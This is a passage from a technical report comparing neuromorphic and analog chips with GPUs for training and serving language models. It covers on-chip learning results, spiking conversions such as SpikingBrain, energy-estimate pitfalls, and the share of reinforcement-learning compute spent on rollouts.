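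Special-purpose designs do much better than Loihi. Renner and colleagues list a 2019 chip by Park and colleagues that trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, using an alternative to backpropagation. It reached 98.1% on MNIST and used 0.000253 millijoules per image. By the same count, that is 4.7 trillion operations per joule, more than the GB200's 8-bit peak. This overstates the chip's efficiency, because the count includes operations that the chip skipped when neurons were silent. Still, Loihi's poor energy figure is little guide to what a neuromorphic chip designed for training could achieve.

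Processing one example at a time creates a bigger problem at scale. At 1.5 milliseconds per example, a single copy of a network would need about 700 years to train on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for LLaMA-3. Finishing in three months would take nearly 3,000 copies, each sharing its weight changes with the others. The Los Alamos circuit cannot share them because it changes its weights immediately after every image. Renner and colleagues also leave open whether the error signals would remain usable after passing through many layers.

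### SpiNNaker2 and its prototype

SpiNNaker2 can combine weight changes from several examples. Béna and colleagues trained a yin-yang classifier on one chip, using 22 examples at a time. With 960 weights, it is by far the smallest network discussed here. The team kept everything in the cores' own memory and left using the board's external memory for later work.

The chip drew 0.45 watts, compared with 13.5 watts for an Nvidia RTX 4070, but it took 61 milliseconds per batch, while the GPU took 6.6. Multiplying power by time gives about 27 millijoules per batch for SpiNNaker2 and 89 for the GPU, so the GPU used thirty times as much power but only about three times as much energy. A network this small also leaves most of the GPU idle.

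More memory alone wouldn't make the method work for large models. The program advances the neurons in discrete time steps, and Béna and colleagues expect the resulting errors to build up in deep networks or over long inputs.

Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues (2022), in *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*, trained a larger network from random weights before the final chip was available. They used a 16-core prototype on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to imitate other chips. The network had 120 recurrent neurons and 25,000 weights, spread over 12 cores, and learned to recognise spoken commands in 12 categories. Its accuracy was 91.12%, practically the same as the software version's average of 91.2%.

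E-prop suits this arrangement because the cores need to exchange only spikes while a recording plays. When it ends, one core calculates the output error and sends it to the others, which update their own weights. *SpiNNaker2* reports that the whole training program fitted into about 680 kilobytes, compared with 859 for backpropagation through time. E-prop still used about 27 bytes per weight, more than the 16 bytes per parameter in ordinary language-model training.

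One pass through the training data took about 20 hours, and all 30 passes took more than 24 days. A V100, a GPU from 2017, needed two hours with batches of 100. It would have needed an estimated 17 days if it had processed one recording at a time. Rostami and colleagues estimate that the finished SpiNNaker2 chip would use one-twelfth as much energy as the GPU did with batches of 100, but they based this on the power draw of a different test chip.

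Matrix multiplication took up more than half of the computing time. SpiNNaker2 has accelerators for this operation, but they handle only integers and e-prop needed floating-point numbers, so training ran on the general-purpose processors. In inference tests by Scholze and colleagues, the accelerators multiplied matrices up to 32 times faster than those processors. So although the chip is flexible enough to train networks, its fastest circuits are meant for inference. Its standard software for spiking networks also supports only fixed weights, so researchers have to write their own training programs.

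### BrainScaleS-2 and the computer in the loop

BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, imitates neurons with analog circuits whose voltages change continuously. *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* describes how researchers trained it on MNIST with a computer in the loop. They shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 16 × 16 because each neuron could take only 256 inputs. The network had one hidden layer of 246 neurons. Because the computer calculated the gradients, the training doesn't count as on-chip learning.

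Each model neuron on BrainScaleS-2 is a physical circuit that runs all the time, so the whole network has to fit on the hardware, whereas a digital chip can load a large network one group of neurons at a time. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) describes a design that links at least 120 chips to make room for larger networks, partly so that researchers can study how to train larger analog systems.

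### Updating a whole matrix in one step

Analog memory arrays can more reasonably be called training hardware, because the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update can all use the same devices. In the forward pass, voltages applied to the rows produce currents in the columns. In the backward pass, the circuit applies the errors as voltages to the columns and measures the currents in the rows. This multiplies the errors by the transpose of the weight matrix, without the second copy of the weights that a Loihi chip needs.

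The weight update can also take place inside the array. It requires the product of each row's input and each column's error, and the array already has wires for the rows and columns. In one common scheme, the circuit sends short random pulses along these wires, with more pulses for larger values. Each pulse has half the voltage needed to change a device, so a device's conductance changes only when pulses on its row and column coincide.

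If the update lasts 20 time slots, and a row carries a pulse in half of them and a column in 40%, the pulses coincide in about 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4 slots. If each coincidence changes the weight by 0.001, the total change is about 0.004, which is proportional to the product of the row and column values. Every device in the grid does this at once, so updating a million weights takes no longer than updating one, whereas Loihi 2 has to read through its synapses.

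Speed would therefore not rule out frontier-scale training. If the forward pass, backward pass and update each took 100 nanoseconds, and all layers worked at the same time on different tokens, one copy of a model could process 15 trillion tokens in about 52 days. That copy would need at least 15 million grids of 256 × 256 devices to hold a trillion weights. Digital circuits would still have to handle attention, which multiplies activations by each other rather than by stored weights.

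### Uneven steps and the Tiki-Taka algorithms

Real devices don't change by equal amounts. For many of them, a pulse that raises the conductance has less effect as the device nears the top of its range, while a pulse that lowers it has more. A simple model, with weights between −1 and 1, is:

Up: Δw = 0.01 · (1 − w)

Down: Δw = −0.01 · (1 + w)

At w = 0.5, an upward pulse adds 0.005 and a downward pulse subtracts 0.015. Gradients are noisy, so a weight that has reached its best value keeps receiving pulses in both directions. These don't cancel out, because the downward steps are larger, and 100 pulses each way in random order would lower the weight from 0.5 to about 0.07. It would stay put only at zero, where the steps are equal.

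Tiki-Taka, a family of algorithms that IBM researchers introduced in 2020, uses this flaw as a filter. It sends the gradient pulses to one array, A, and keeps most or all of each weight's value in another, C. Every so often the circuit reads a column of A and adds a fraction of the result to the matching column of C.

In the model above, if upward and downward pulses are equally common, A returns to zero and C stops changing. If 60% of the pulses are upward, A settles where 0.6 · (1 − a) = 0.4 · (1 + a), which gives a = 0.2, and it keeps increasing C. Noise mostly cancels in A, while a consistent gradient still changes C.

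The method depends on knowing each device's balance point, where its upward and downward steps are equal, because the circuit has to treat that point as zero. This point varies between devices because of manufacturing differences. Later versions add a digital buffer that collects readings from A before they reach C, and periodically reverse the signs so that errors in the zero point average out. The algorithm doubles the number of arrays needed, and a 16-bit buffer for each of a trillion weights would take 2 terabytes of ordinary memory.

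Other problems remain. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of glass-like material, conductance drifts downwards with time:

G(t) = G_0 · (t / t_0)^(−ν)

With a typical drift exponent of ν = 0.05, a device that isn't rewritten for three months keeps about 45% of the conductance it had one second after it was last written. Training can correct for drift, but the correction uses up some of the updates.

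The converters at the edges of the array also limit precision. If the largest error in a list is 1, an 8-bit converter rounds everything smaller than about 0.004 to zero. The circuit can rescale each list first, but a single large error will still cause the small ones to be rounded to zero.

Researchers have tested Tiki-Taka mostly in simulations of analog devices. These simulations show that the algorithm tolerates the faults the researchers modeled, but they can't show how millions of real devices would behave over months of training. Laboratories have trained small classifiers in physical arrays since 2015, often with a conventional computer calculating the updates.

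In *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn*, the researchers first trained a spiking network to adapt quickly, together with a second network that generates its learning signals. They then moved the first network's starting weights to real phase-change memory hardware and adapted them to each new robot-control task with a single e-prop update. This is close to fine-tuning, and it avoids most of the problems above because uneven steps have little chance to add up in one update.

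### Wear

Each rewrite also wears the device slightly. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million takes a million weight updates. Flash memory usually lasts for around 100,000 rewrites, so it would fail about a tenth of the way through. Commonly quoted figures for phase-change and resistive memory range from about a million to a billion rewrites, enough for one to a thousand such training runs.

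This calculation assumes that each device changes only once per batch. But the one-step update multiplies one list of inputs by one list of errors, both from a single token, so a batch of 15 million tokens needs 15 million updates and the whole run needs 15 trillion. If a device received a pulse for only one token in a hundred, it would still receive 150 billion pulses, 150 times the upper figure for endurance. Devices might last longer than that figure because training pulses are gentler than the full switching cycles used in most endurance tests, but the usual figures don't show how much longer.

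The alternative is to add up the gradients in digital memory and write the result to the array once per batch. That brings the number of writes back to a million. But it gives up the one-step update, because the summed changes no longer have the row-times-column form, and it brings back the gradient memory that the array was supposed to make unnecessary. Tiki-Taka falls in between, with array A taking most of the wear and C much less, so a designer could use more durable devices for A.

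### The largest networks trained in hardware

The table leaves out simulations. Weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes, except for the SpiNNaker 2 prototype.

| Hardware | Trained weights | Task | Accuracy | How it learned | Done off the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Hajizada and colleagues) | Up to 384,000 | Objects in 40 categories | 90.0% | Stored examples | Feature extraction on a GPU, checking answers |
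| Loihi (Renner and colleagues) | 318,000 | Fashion-MNIST | 79% | Backpropagation from random weights | Image preparation, accuracy measurement |
| Digital chip by Park and colleagues | 199,000 | MNIST | 98.1% | Alternative to backpropagation | — |
| Loihi (Renner and colleagues) | 164,000 | MNIST | 95.7% | Backpropagation from random weights | Image preparation, accuracy measurement |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 65,000 | MNIST at 16 × 16 pixels | — | Computer in the loop | Gradients and weight updates |
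| SpiNNaker 2 prototype (Rostami and colleagues) | 25,000 | Spoken commands | 91.12% | E-prop from random weights | Audio preparation, choice of training settings |
| SpiNNaker2 (Béna and colleagues) | 960 | Yin-yang figure | Close to PyTorch | EventProp from random weights | Choice of training settings |
| Phase-change memory | — | Robot control | — | One update to pretrained weights | All earlier training |

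The network with the most weights only stored examples. Of the networks trained from random weights, the spoken-command network took the most computation, roughly 2.7 × 10^13 operations. This estimate assumes six operations per weight in each of a recording's 100 time steps, over 30 passes through about 60,000 recordings. SOLO's largest run on GPUs used about 7 million times that amount, and a frontier-scale run would use about 4 trillion times that amount.

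This gap is partly due to the researchers' goals. Hajizada's and Rostami's teams wanted small devices that adapt to their surroundings on little power, and a few hundred thousand weights may be plenty for that. The hardware may therefore be able to train larger networks than these. But because the networks were so small, the hardest parts of large-scale training, such as passing errors through dozens of layers and combining gradients from thousands of chips, remain untested on any of these machines.

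## Training on GPUs and deploying on neuromorphic chips

The networks that learned on neuromorphic chips had a few hundred thousand weights at most. Developers can avoid that limit with a hybrid pipeline, in which they train or convert a model on GPUs and then load the finished weights onto a neuromorphic chip for inference. Researchers have converted language models with up to 76 billion parameters into spiking versions. But the models that have run on neuromorphic hardware are much smaller, and most of the published energy savings were calculated rather than measured.

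### From activations to spikes

A layer of an ordinary language model multiplies a list of activations by a matrix of weights. Conversion replaces the multiplications with additions. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, first turn each activation into a whole number, its spike count:

θ = mean(|x|) / k

n_i = round(x_i / θ)

Here x_i is an activation and n_i is its spike count. The threshold θ rises with the average size of the activations and falls as k increases. A lower threshold gives finer steps and more spikes.

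The count then becomes a train of spikes, one for each binary digit that equals 1. A spike at the first time step is worth 1, at the second 2 and at the third 4, and negative counts use negative spikes. The layer's output is:

y = θ · Σ_t 2^(t−1) · W · s[t]

The list s[t] contains the spikes at step t, each 1, −1 or 0. Multiplying the weights W by s[t] only requires adding or subtracting weights, and doubling a binary number only requires shifting it one place.

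Take a layer with four inputs and two outputs, A and B. The average size of the activations is 0.6, so with k = 3 the threshold is 0.2:

| Activation | Count | Spike worth 1 | Spike worth 2 | Spike worth 4 | Weight to A | Weight to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| −0.58 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.74 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

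For output A, the spikes worth 1 give 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the spike worth 2 gives −0.2, and the spikes worth 4 give 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The total is 0.3 − 2 · 0.2 + 4 · 0.6 = 2.3, and multiplying by the threshold gives 0.46. The same steps give −0.06 for B. Ordinary multiplication gives 0.426 and −0.082, so rounding caused small errors in both.

Binary digits shorten the spike train for a count of 255 to eight time steps, from the 255 needed with one spike per unit. But the converted neurons lose most of what distinguishes spiking neurons. They have no leak, and the timing of a spike only shows which binary digit it stands for. Ordinary digital circuits can also multiply one binary digit at a time, so the method is closer to low-precision arithmetic than to a model of the brain.

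Pan and colleagues use spikes only to multiply activations by stored weights, not in attention. This avoids the loss of accuracy that Xue and colleagues found when an image model trained with whole numbers ran on spikes.

The example also shows how sparsity figures can mislead. Its spike trains have 12 slots and only 5 spikes, so they are 58% empty, but only one of the four inputs never spikes. If the chip rereads a weight for every spike, output A needs five reads, one more than ordinary multiplication.

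The 7-billion-parameter version of SpikingBrain has the same pattern. In its spike trains, 69.15% of time steps have no spike, but only 18.4% of inputs send no spikes at all, and the average input sends 1.13. A chip that read a weight for every spike would do 13% more reads than one that read each weight once. It would save reads only if it held each weight until the whole spike train had passed.

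### SpikingBrain's 150 billion tokens

SpikingBrain-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Besides adding spikes, Pan and colleagues replaced its attention, which compares each token with every earlier one and so needs more memory as the text gets longer. In half the layers, the new attention looks back only about 4,000 tokens. In the other half it keeps a running summary S, which in its simplest form is:

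S[t] = S[t−1] + k[t]ᵀ · v[t]

o[t] = q[t] · S[t]

The model calculates the lists k, v and q from the current token, and o is the output. The summary stays the same size however long the text is, which suits chips with little memory in each core.

The team then continued training on about 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of C550 GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. The first 100 billion tokens came in sequences of about 8,000, and the rest in sequences of up to 128,000. In a speed test, each GPU processed 1,558 tokens a second, running at 23.4% of its peak. At that rate, 256 GPUs would process 150 billion tokens in a little over four days, though the longest sequences would run more slowly.

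The 6ND rule gives the compute for the conversion:

6 · (7 × 10^9) · (1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 6.3 × 10^21 operations

Pan and colleagues list 18 trillion training tokens for Qwen2.5, so its original training took about 7.6 × 10^23 operations and the conversion added 0.8% to that. They report a figure of under 2%, comparing the conversion with a typical run of about 10 trillion tokens.

They also made a 76-billion-parameter version from the same 7-billion-parameter model. In most layers, they copied the feed-forward weights into 16 experts plus one that is always active. Each token uses 12 billion of the parameters. Training on 160 billion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, which is 1.5% of the operations used to train the original model and roughly 1/9,000 of those in a frontier-scale run.

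Adding the spikes required very little of this training. The team tuned the settings on 128 short texts, which took about an hour and a half on one GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.0% to 68.8% for that model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger one.

The new attention reduced accuracy more than the spikes did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8% before the team added spikes, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, training each variant on 5 billion tokens. The original scored 61.8%, the version with spikes 61.2% and the version with new attention 56.1%.

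The best-known speedup also comes from SpikingBrain-7B's attention mechanism. The model starts responding to a 4-million-token prompt over 100 times sooner than Qwen2.5, but both models ran on Nvidia H100s, and the SpikingBrain team extrapolated Qwen2.5's time at that length.

SpikingBrain-7B would fit in the memory of a Hala Point system. At 8 bits per weight, it needs about 420 Loihi 2 chips, a little over a third of the system's total. But the team ran its tests on GPUs and, for a 1-billion-parameter version, on an ordinary desktop processor.

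### Preparing a model for coarse or noisy hardware

Conversion involves rounding, which causes the most trouble when a few activations are far larger than the rest. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, reduce this problem by rotating the activations before rounding them. Rotating the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees, for example, gives (5.7, 5.7), which needs a smaller range. The opposite rotation, applied to the weights, leaves the output unchanged:

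x · W = (x · Q) · (Qᵀ · W)

Q is the rotation matrix. The method needs no retraining. The team tested it on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reported accuracy on a par with the best ordinary models that use 4-bit numbers.

When rounding the weights makes a model too inaccurate, developers can train the model to tolerate it. The GPU keeps a precise copy of each weight but uses the rounded value in the forward pass. Suppose the chip can store weights only in steps of 0.25 and the precise weight is 0.40. The forward pass uses 0.50. If the update lowers the precise weight by 0.05 to 0.35, the next forward pass uses 0.25.

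Rounding has no usable slope, for the same reason that a spike has none. The backward pass usually ignores the rounding and treats the slope as 1, which is a cruder version of a surrogate gradient. IBM's fine-tuning of Granite for NorthPole served the same purpose with 4-bit weights. The language model that Abreu and colleagues put on Loihi 2 goes further by limiting each of its main weights to −c, 0 or c, where c is a scaling factor. Each input is therefore added, subtracted or skipped. About 35% of the weights are zero.

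For analog memory arrays, the training program can add random errors to the weights in each forward pass:

y = (W + ε) · x

The errors ε change every time, so the model can't learn to cancel them and has to find weights that work despite them. Suppose two inputs both equal 1 and the output should be 1. The weights 0.5 and 0.5 give that answer, and so do 5 and −4. In an analog array, noise tends to grow with the largest weight the array has to represent. If each device's noise is 5% of that largest weight, the typical output error is 0.035 for the first pair and 0.35 for the second. Training with noise therefore favours small weights that don't depend on cancelling each other.

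Training with simulated noise works only as well as that noise matches the real device's. It can't account for a fault in one particular chip, but training with that chip in the loop can help compensate for it.

Digital chips can also behave differently from the simulation. In many training programs, a spike reaches the next layer within the same time step, and a neuron that fires keeps any potential above the threshold. On Loihi, the spike arrives a step later, and the reset discards the excess. Oh and Lee ran one small trained network under both sets of rules. Its accuracy was 94.1% under one and 92.2% under the other, and using firing rates from the training rules raised the estimate of energy use on Loihi 2 by 13%.

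### SpikingBrain2.0

SpikingBrain's successor, from April 2026, needed much less training. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model by continuing its training on 14 billion tokens. Only the last of the model's 36 layers keeps full attention. Nine others attend only to the most relevant blocks of earlier text, and the remaining 26 combine an improved running summary with a short window of recent text.

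These changes initially raised the model's loss above 10, close to that of random guessing. The team restored it through distillation, training it to match the original Qwen3's next-token probabilities and attention-layer outputs. After 3 billion tokens and 400 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, the model had recovered 96% of the original's MMLU score.

Converting the language model, including later fine-tuning, took 4,656 A100-hours, or about six days on 32 GPUs. The 6ND rule gives 4.2 × 10^20 operations for the 14 billion tokens. The true total is higher because the rule leaves out the teacher's calculations, attention over long texts and the fine-tuning.

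The conversion preserved general ability better than difficult reasoning. Across eight tests, the converted model averaged 66.3%, compared with 69.6% for Qwen3-4B. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the converted model's reasoning version scored 33%, rising to 47% after further training, compared with 77% for the reasoning version of Qwen3. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of sufficiently hard problems in their training data.

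The neuromorphic figures for SpikingBrain2.0 come from a circuit design, not a finished chip. The team designed an array for spiking matrix multiplication, used design software to estimate its size in a 28-nanometre process, and simulated its logic gates to estimate its power. The array would take up 70.6% less area than an ordinary 8-bit design and draw 46.5% less power at the same clock speed (317 milliwatts instead of 593).

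The spiking design draws less power but may not use less energy per result, because it turns each activation into seven time steps and processes them one after another. If the ordinary design finishes a multiplication in one clock cycle and the spiking design needs seven, the spiking design would use about 3.7 times as much energy. The comparison also covers only the multiplication circuit, and most of a language model's energy use during inference may come from moving weights.

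### What the estimates leave out

Pan and colleagues' energy estimate for the first SpikingBrain includes only arithmetic. Each spike adds an 8-bit weight, which takes about 0.03 picojoules, so 1.13 spikes take 0.034. An ordinary 8-bit multiplication and addition takes 0.23 picojoules, and a 16-bit one takes 1.5. On these figures, spikes use 85% less energy than the 8-bit operation and 97.7% less than the 16-bit one.

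Pan and colleagues call the assumptions idealized. Memory delivers weights in blocks, so a chip may have to fetch the weights of silent inputs along with those of active ones. The circuits that detect and route spikes also use energy, and the number of spikes varies with the text.

Memory access uses far more energy than the arithmetic in this estimate. In Oh and Lee's model of Loihi 2, one spike arriving at one synapse uses about 23 picojoules, mostly to read the weight. That is hundreds of times the 0.034 picojoules in the estimate. Ordinary chips read weights too, so a large percentage saving on arithmetic may barely change total energy use on either kind of hardware.

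Arithmetic-only estimates like this one are the norm, and 13 of the 17 papers in Oh and Lee's survey relied on them. To see how much the method leaves out, Oh and Lee used their simulator, SpikeBill, to place three spiking image classifiers on Loihi 2 chips. Each row from the third onwards adds another cost:

| Energy per image, in millijoules | Spike-driven Transformer | Spikingformer | Spike-driven Transformer V2 |
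|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 4.5 | 7.5 | 32.8 |
| Additions, counted as on a chip | 8.5 | 7.4 | 24.2 |
| With the energy to read weights | 185 | 158 | 588 |
| With neuron updates and messages | 249 | 221 | 721 |
| With static power | 353 | 317 | 970 |
| Ratio to the published estimate | 78 | 42 | 30 |
| Loihi 2 chips needed | 164 | 168 | 189 |

The ratios of 30 to 78 use the simulator's central values. No real arrangement of the network could reach Oh and Lee's lower bound of 10 to 26, which assumes that the chips store each weight only once and that every uncertain value is as favourable as possible. With the extra energy use included, the first model would use more energy on the chips than Spikingformer, although its published estimate is lower.

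Static power is high partly because the models need so many chips. An image model applies the same weights at many positions in the picture, but Loihi's cores can't share memory, so each group of cores needs its own copy. The weights alone would fit on 17 to 24 chips.

SpikeBill also found that some spiking models make little use of spikes. In SpikeGPT, a language model with 216 million parameters, most layers receive ordinary numbers instead of spikes, and spikes cause only about 3 in every 100,000 additions.

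The simulator's accuracy is uncertain. Oh and Lee took no measurements on chips. Intel hasn't published how much energy each operation uses on Loihi 2, so they multiplied the figures for the first Loihi by 0.65, a factor chosen to match one published test with a driving network. A second workload implied a reasonably close factor of 0.56. For a third, an audio denoiser, the simulator predicted 0.16 to 0.31 milliwatts of dynamic power, but the published measurement was 3.48 milliwatts. Oh and Lee suspect that input, output and the chip's embedded processors used the additional power, but they didn't test this.

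That failed test makes the exact ratios unreliable, but it doesn't support the published estimates, because the simulator's result was too low. The ratios also don't show that ordinary networks use less energy than spiking ones, because Oh and Lee counted the extra sources of energy use only for spiking models, and ordinary networks share some of them.

### Language models on real hardware

The efficiency of inference in practice depends on energy per token, speed, batch size and model quality. Energy per token is the power a system draws divided by the tokens it produces per second. Speed can mean either total tokens per second or how quickly one user receives them. Batch size is the number of requests the system processes together. Model quality matters because a smaller or less capable model usually takes less energy to run.

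A chip can easily look good on one of these measures at the expense of another. Tests with a single user favour chips that store weights next to their computing circuits, while tests with many simultaneous users favour GPUs.

Abreu and colleagues' model used almost seven times as much energy on Loihi 2 as they first calculated. They ran one of its 24 blocks on a single chip and calculated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per generated token. When they ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips, they measured 405 millijoules. The paper's main text describes its Loihi 2 figures as estimates, but the appendix shows that the 405-millijoule figure comes from the 24-chip run.

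The speed fell from a predicted 71.3 tokens a second to 41.5, and the power rose about fourfold to 16.8 watts. During generation each token passes through the blocks in turn, so one chip works while 23 wait, but the prediction had already included the waiting chips' static power. Oh and Lee attribute the additional power, about half a watt per chip, to the links between chips, the embedded processors and the connection to the host computer. Abreu and colleagues expect better software to bring the total power closer to their original figure.

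Their main baseline is Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, the small computer that Shoesmith and colleagues also used. With one user, the Jetson used about 720 to 1,200 millijoules per token to run two ordinary language models of 400 and 500 million parameters. Loihi 2 was thus 1.8 to 3 times as energy-efficient and about three times as fast.

The models differed in quality as well as size. In a GPU simulation, the version prepared for Loihi 2 averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests where random guessing would average about 33%. The 500-million-parameter Qwen model on the Jetson averaged 51.1%. Most of the gap between the two models probably reflects Qwen's better training, since an ordinary Transformer with the same size and similar training as the Loihi 2 model scored 41.1%.

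Loihi 2's 25-fold energy advantage over an H100 running the same model is less convincing. The GPU took about 75 milliseconds per token, although an H100 can read all the weights of such a small model from memory in well under one millisecond. Nearly all of that time must have been overhead, so better GPU software could greatly reduce Loihi 2's advantage.

The Loihi 2 figure also excludes the layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers and the layer that turns the final output into a score for each possible next token. The scoring layer would need another seven chips. If each drew as much power as the others, the total would rise to about 520 millijoules per token, and the advantage over the more efficient Jetson runs would shrink to about 1.4 times.

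The chips that are idle during generation could process other users' tokens, much as Loihi 2 already keeps all its chips busy when it processes input text. But processing many tokens together helps GPUs even more.

A larger spiking model, with 1.5 billion parameters, has run on a reconfigurable chip of the kind Rostami and colleagues used for their SpiNNaker 2 prototype. *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (2025) describes a custom design that generates 161.8 tokens a second at a dynamic power of 13.849 watts, or about 86 millijoules per token. Dynamic power excludes what the chip draws when idle, and engineers often estimate it with design software, so the system's actual energy use per token could be considerably higher.

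The paper reports 19.8 times the energy efficiency and 2.2 times the speed of an Nvidia A800. Those ratios imply that the GPU produced about 74 tokens a second. An A800 can read about 2 terabytes of memory a second, enough to read 1.5 billion 16-bit weights over 600 times. This baseline therefore also seems to have run far below the GPU's capacity.

NorthPole has run the largest model of the three. In DeBole and colleagues' system, 84 cards hold one copy of Granite 8B, and a full rack runs three copies. Each copy serves 28 users and gives each a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, so a rack generates about 30,000 tokens a second. The rack draws 30 kilowatts, or about 1 joule per token.

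| | Loihi 2 | Programmable chip | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Abreu and colleagues | *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* | DeBole and colleagues |
| Parameters | 370 million | 1.5 billion | 8 billion |
| Hardware | 24 chips | One VCK190 board | 84 cards |
| Energy per token | 405 mJ | 86 mJ, without idle power | About 1,000 mJ, with servers |
| Total tokens per second | 41.5 | 161.8 | About 10,000 |
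| Users at once | 1 | — | 28 |
| Model quality | 39.8% on six tests, in GPU simulation | — | 4-bit weights, fine-tuned to recover accuracy |
| Baseline | Similar-sized models on a Jetson; the same model on an H100 | A800 GPU | — |
| Energy saving | 1.8 to 3 times; about 25 times | 19.8 times | — |
| Basis of the energy figure | Measured on 24 chips | Calculated from reported power and speed | Calculated from the rack's power and speed |

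The energy figures can't be ranked directly, because the models, the number of users and the equipment counted all differ. To measure how much energy NorthPole saves, someone would need to run Granite on a GPU with the same number of users and at the same speed.

A rough calculation suggests that NorthPole may save no energy compared with the newest GPUs. By Nesov's figures, a GB200 can read Granite's 4 gigabytes of 4-bit weights in half a millisecond, and its share of the rack's power is about 1.9 kilowatts. It would also have to read the stored context of all 28 users, but it should have time to do both in the 2.8 milliseconds NorthPole takes per token. If it matched that speed, it would use about 0.2 joules per token, a fifth of NorthPole's figure. The GB200 is a much newer chip, so the comparison is more useful for choosing which machine to buy than for judging which design is better.

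### The largest model so far

If NorthPole counts as neuromorphic, the largest model known to have run on neuromorphic silicon has 8 billion parameters. It ran at high speed but with no demonstrated energy saving over a current GPU. Otherwise, the largest is the 370-million-parameter model on Loihi 2, without its first and last layers. That model used 1.8 to 3 times less energy than similar-sized models on a small GPU computer, when each served a single user. The 1.5-billion-parameter model falls between them in size, but it ran on a programmable chip that only imitates a custom chip someone might later build.

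A trillion-parameter model is 125 times the size of Granite 8B. If the number of NorthPole cards grew in proportion, the larger model would need about 10,500 cards, or 37 racks drawing 1.1 megawatts. That is small for a data centre, so a company with enough cards could probably run such a model, but it would still have to train it on other machines.

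## Whether inference hardware can contribute to training

Inference hardware like NorthPole can't change its own weights, but it could contribute to training because much of modern training consists of running a model. Developers have models generate answers and learn from the good ones, and they train new models on the output of existing ones. Inference hardware could generate both the answers and the output. Some researchers also train with forward passes alone, and inference hardware could do almost all of that work.

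### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn this way.

In each cycle, the model generates several answers, called rollouts, to each task in a batch. A checking program or another model scores the rollouts, for example by running the code they contain. A training program then uses the scores to update the weights, which takes a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. Finally, the system copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next cycle begins.

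GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the others for the same task:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the model writes four programs and one passes its tests, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the working program has an advantage A of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the working program more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four programs pass, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

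Generating the rollouts is pure inference, and so is scoring them with another model. Only the weight update needs a machine that can train.

### How much of the work is rollouts

*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rollouts took 84% of training time for code and 91% for mathematics in models of 32 billion parameters, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%. The share was lower in tests on models of 1.5 billion parameters, with an average of 65% across four algorithms in *SRT* (2026) and at least 50% in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026).

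*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), cites measurements of the rollout share from about 70% to over 90%. The team's own tests gave 49%, rising to 58% with longer reasoning, so the share depends on answer length.

Rollouts take up a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if training uses every generated token once, rollouts account for a quarter of the operations. If they take 85% of the time, the GPUs perform operations about 17 times more slowly during generation than during the update.

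GPUs are used inefficiently during rollout, the phase of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers to learn from. One reason is that the model generates tokens one after another, so the GPU spends most of its time reading weights and stored context from memory. Another is that answers vary in length, so GPUs that finish early must wait for the rest. In one run by He and colleagues, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

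Reinforcement learning's share of total training has grown. According to *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, it started so small that developers could increase it 10- or 100-fold before doubling a model's total compute. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has since passed that point. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company increased reinforcement learning 20-fold over the model's previous version and used more compute on post-training than on pretraining the base model.

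According to a Cursor graphic cited in Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, about 85% of the total compute for the later Composer 2.5 went to Cursor's own further training and reinforcement learning, which started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The share may be lower at companies that pretrain larger models themselves, but they rarely publish it.

The effect on a model's abilities can be large even when pretraining has barely improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

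### How much GPU work would disappear

If all rollouts moved to other chips, the GPU time saved would be reinforcement learning's share of GPU time multiplied by the share of that time spent on rollouts:

| Reinforcement learning's share of GPU time | Rollouts take 50% of it | Rollouts take 70% | Rollouts take 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| 85% | 43% | 60% | 77% |

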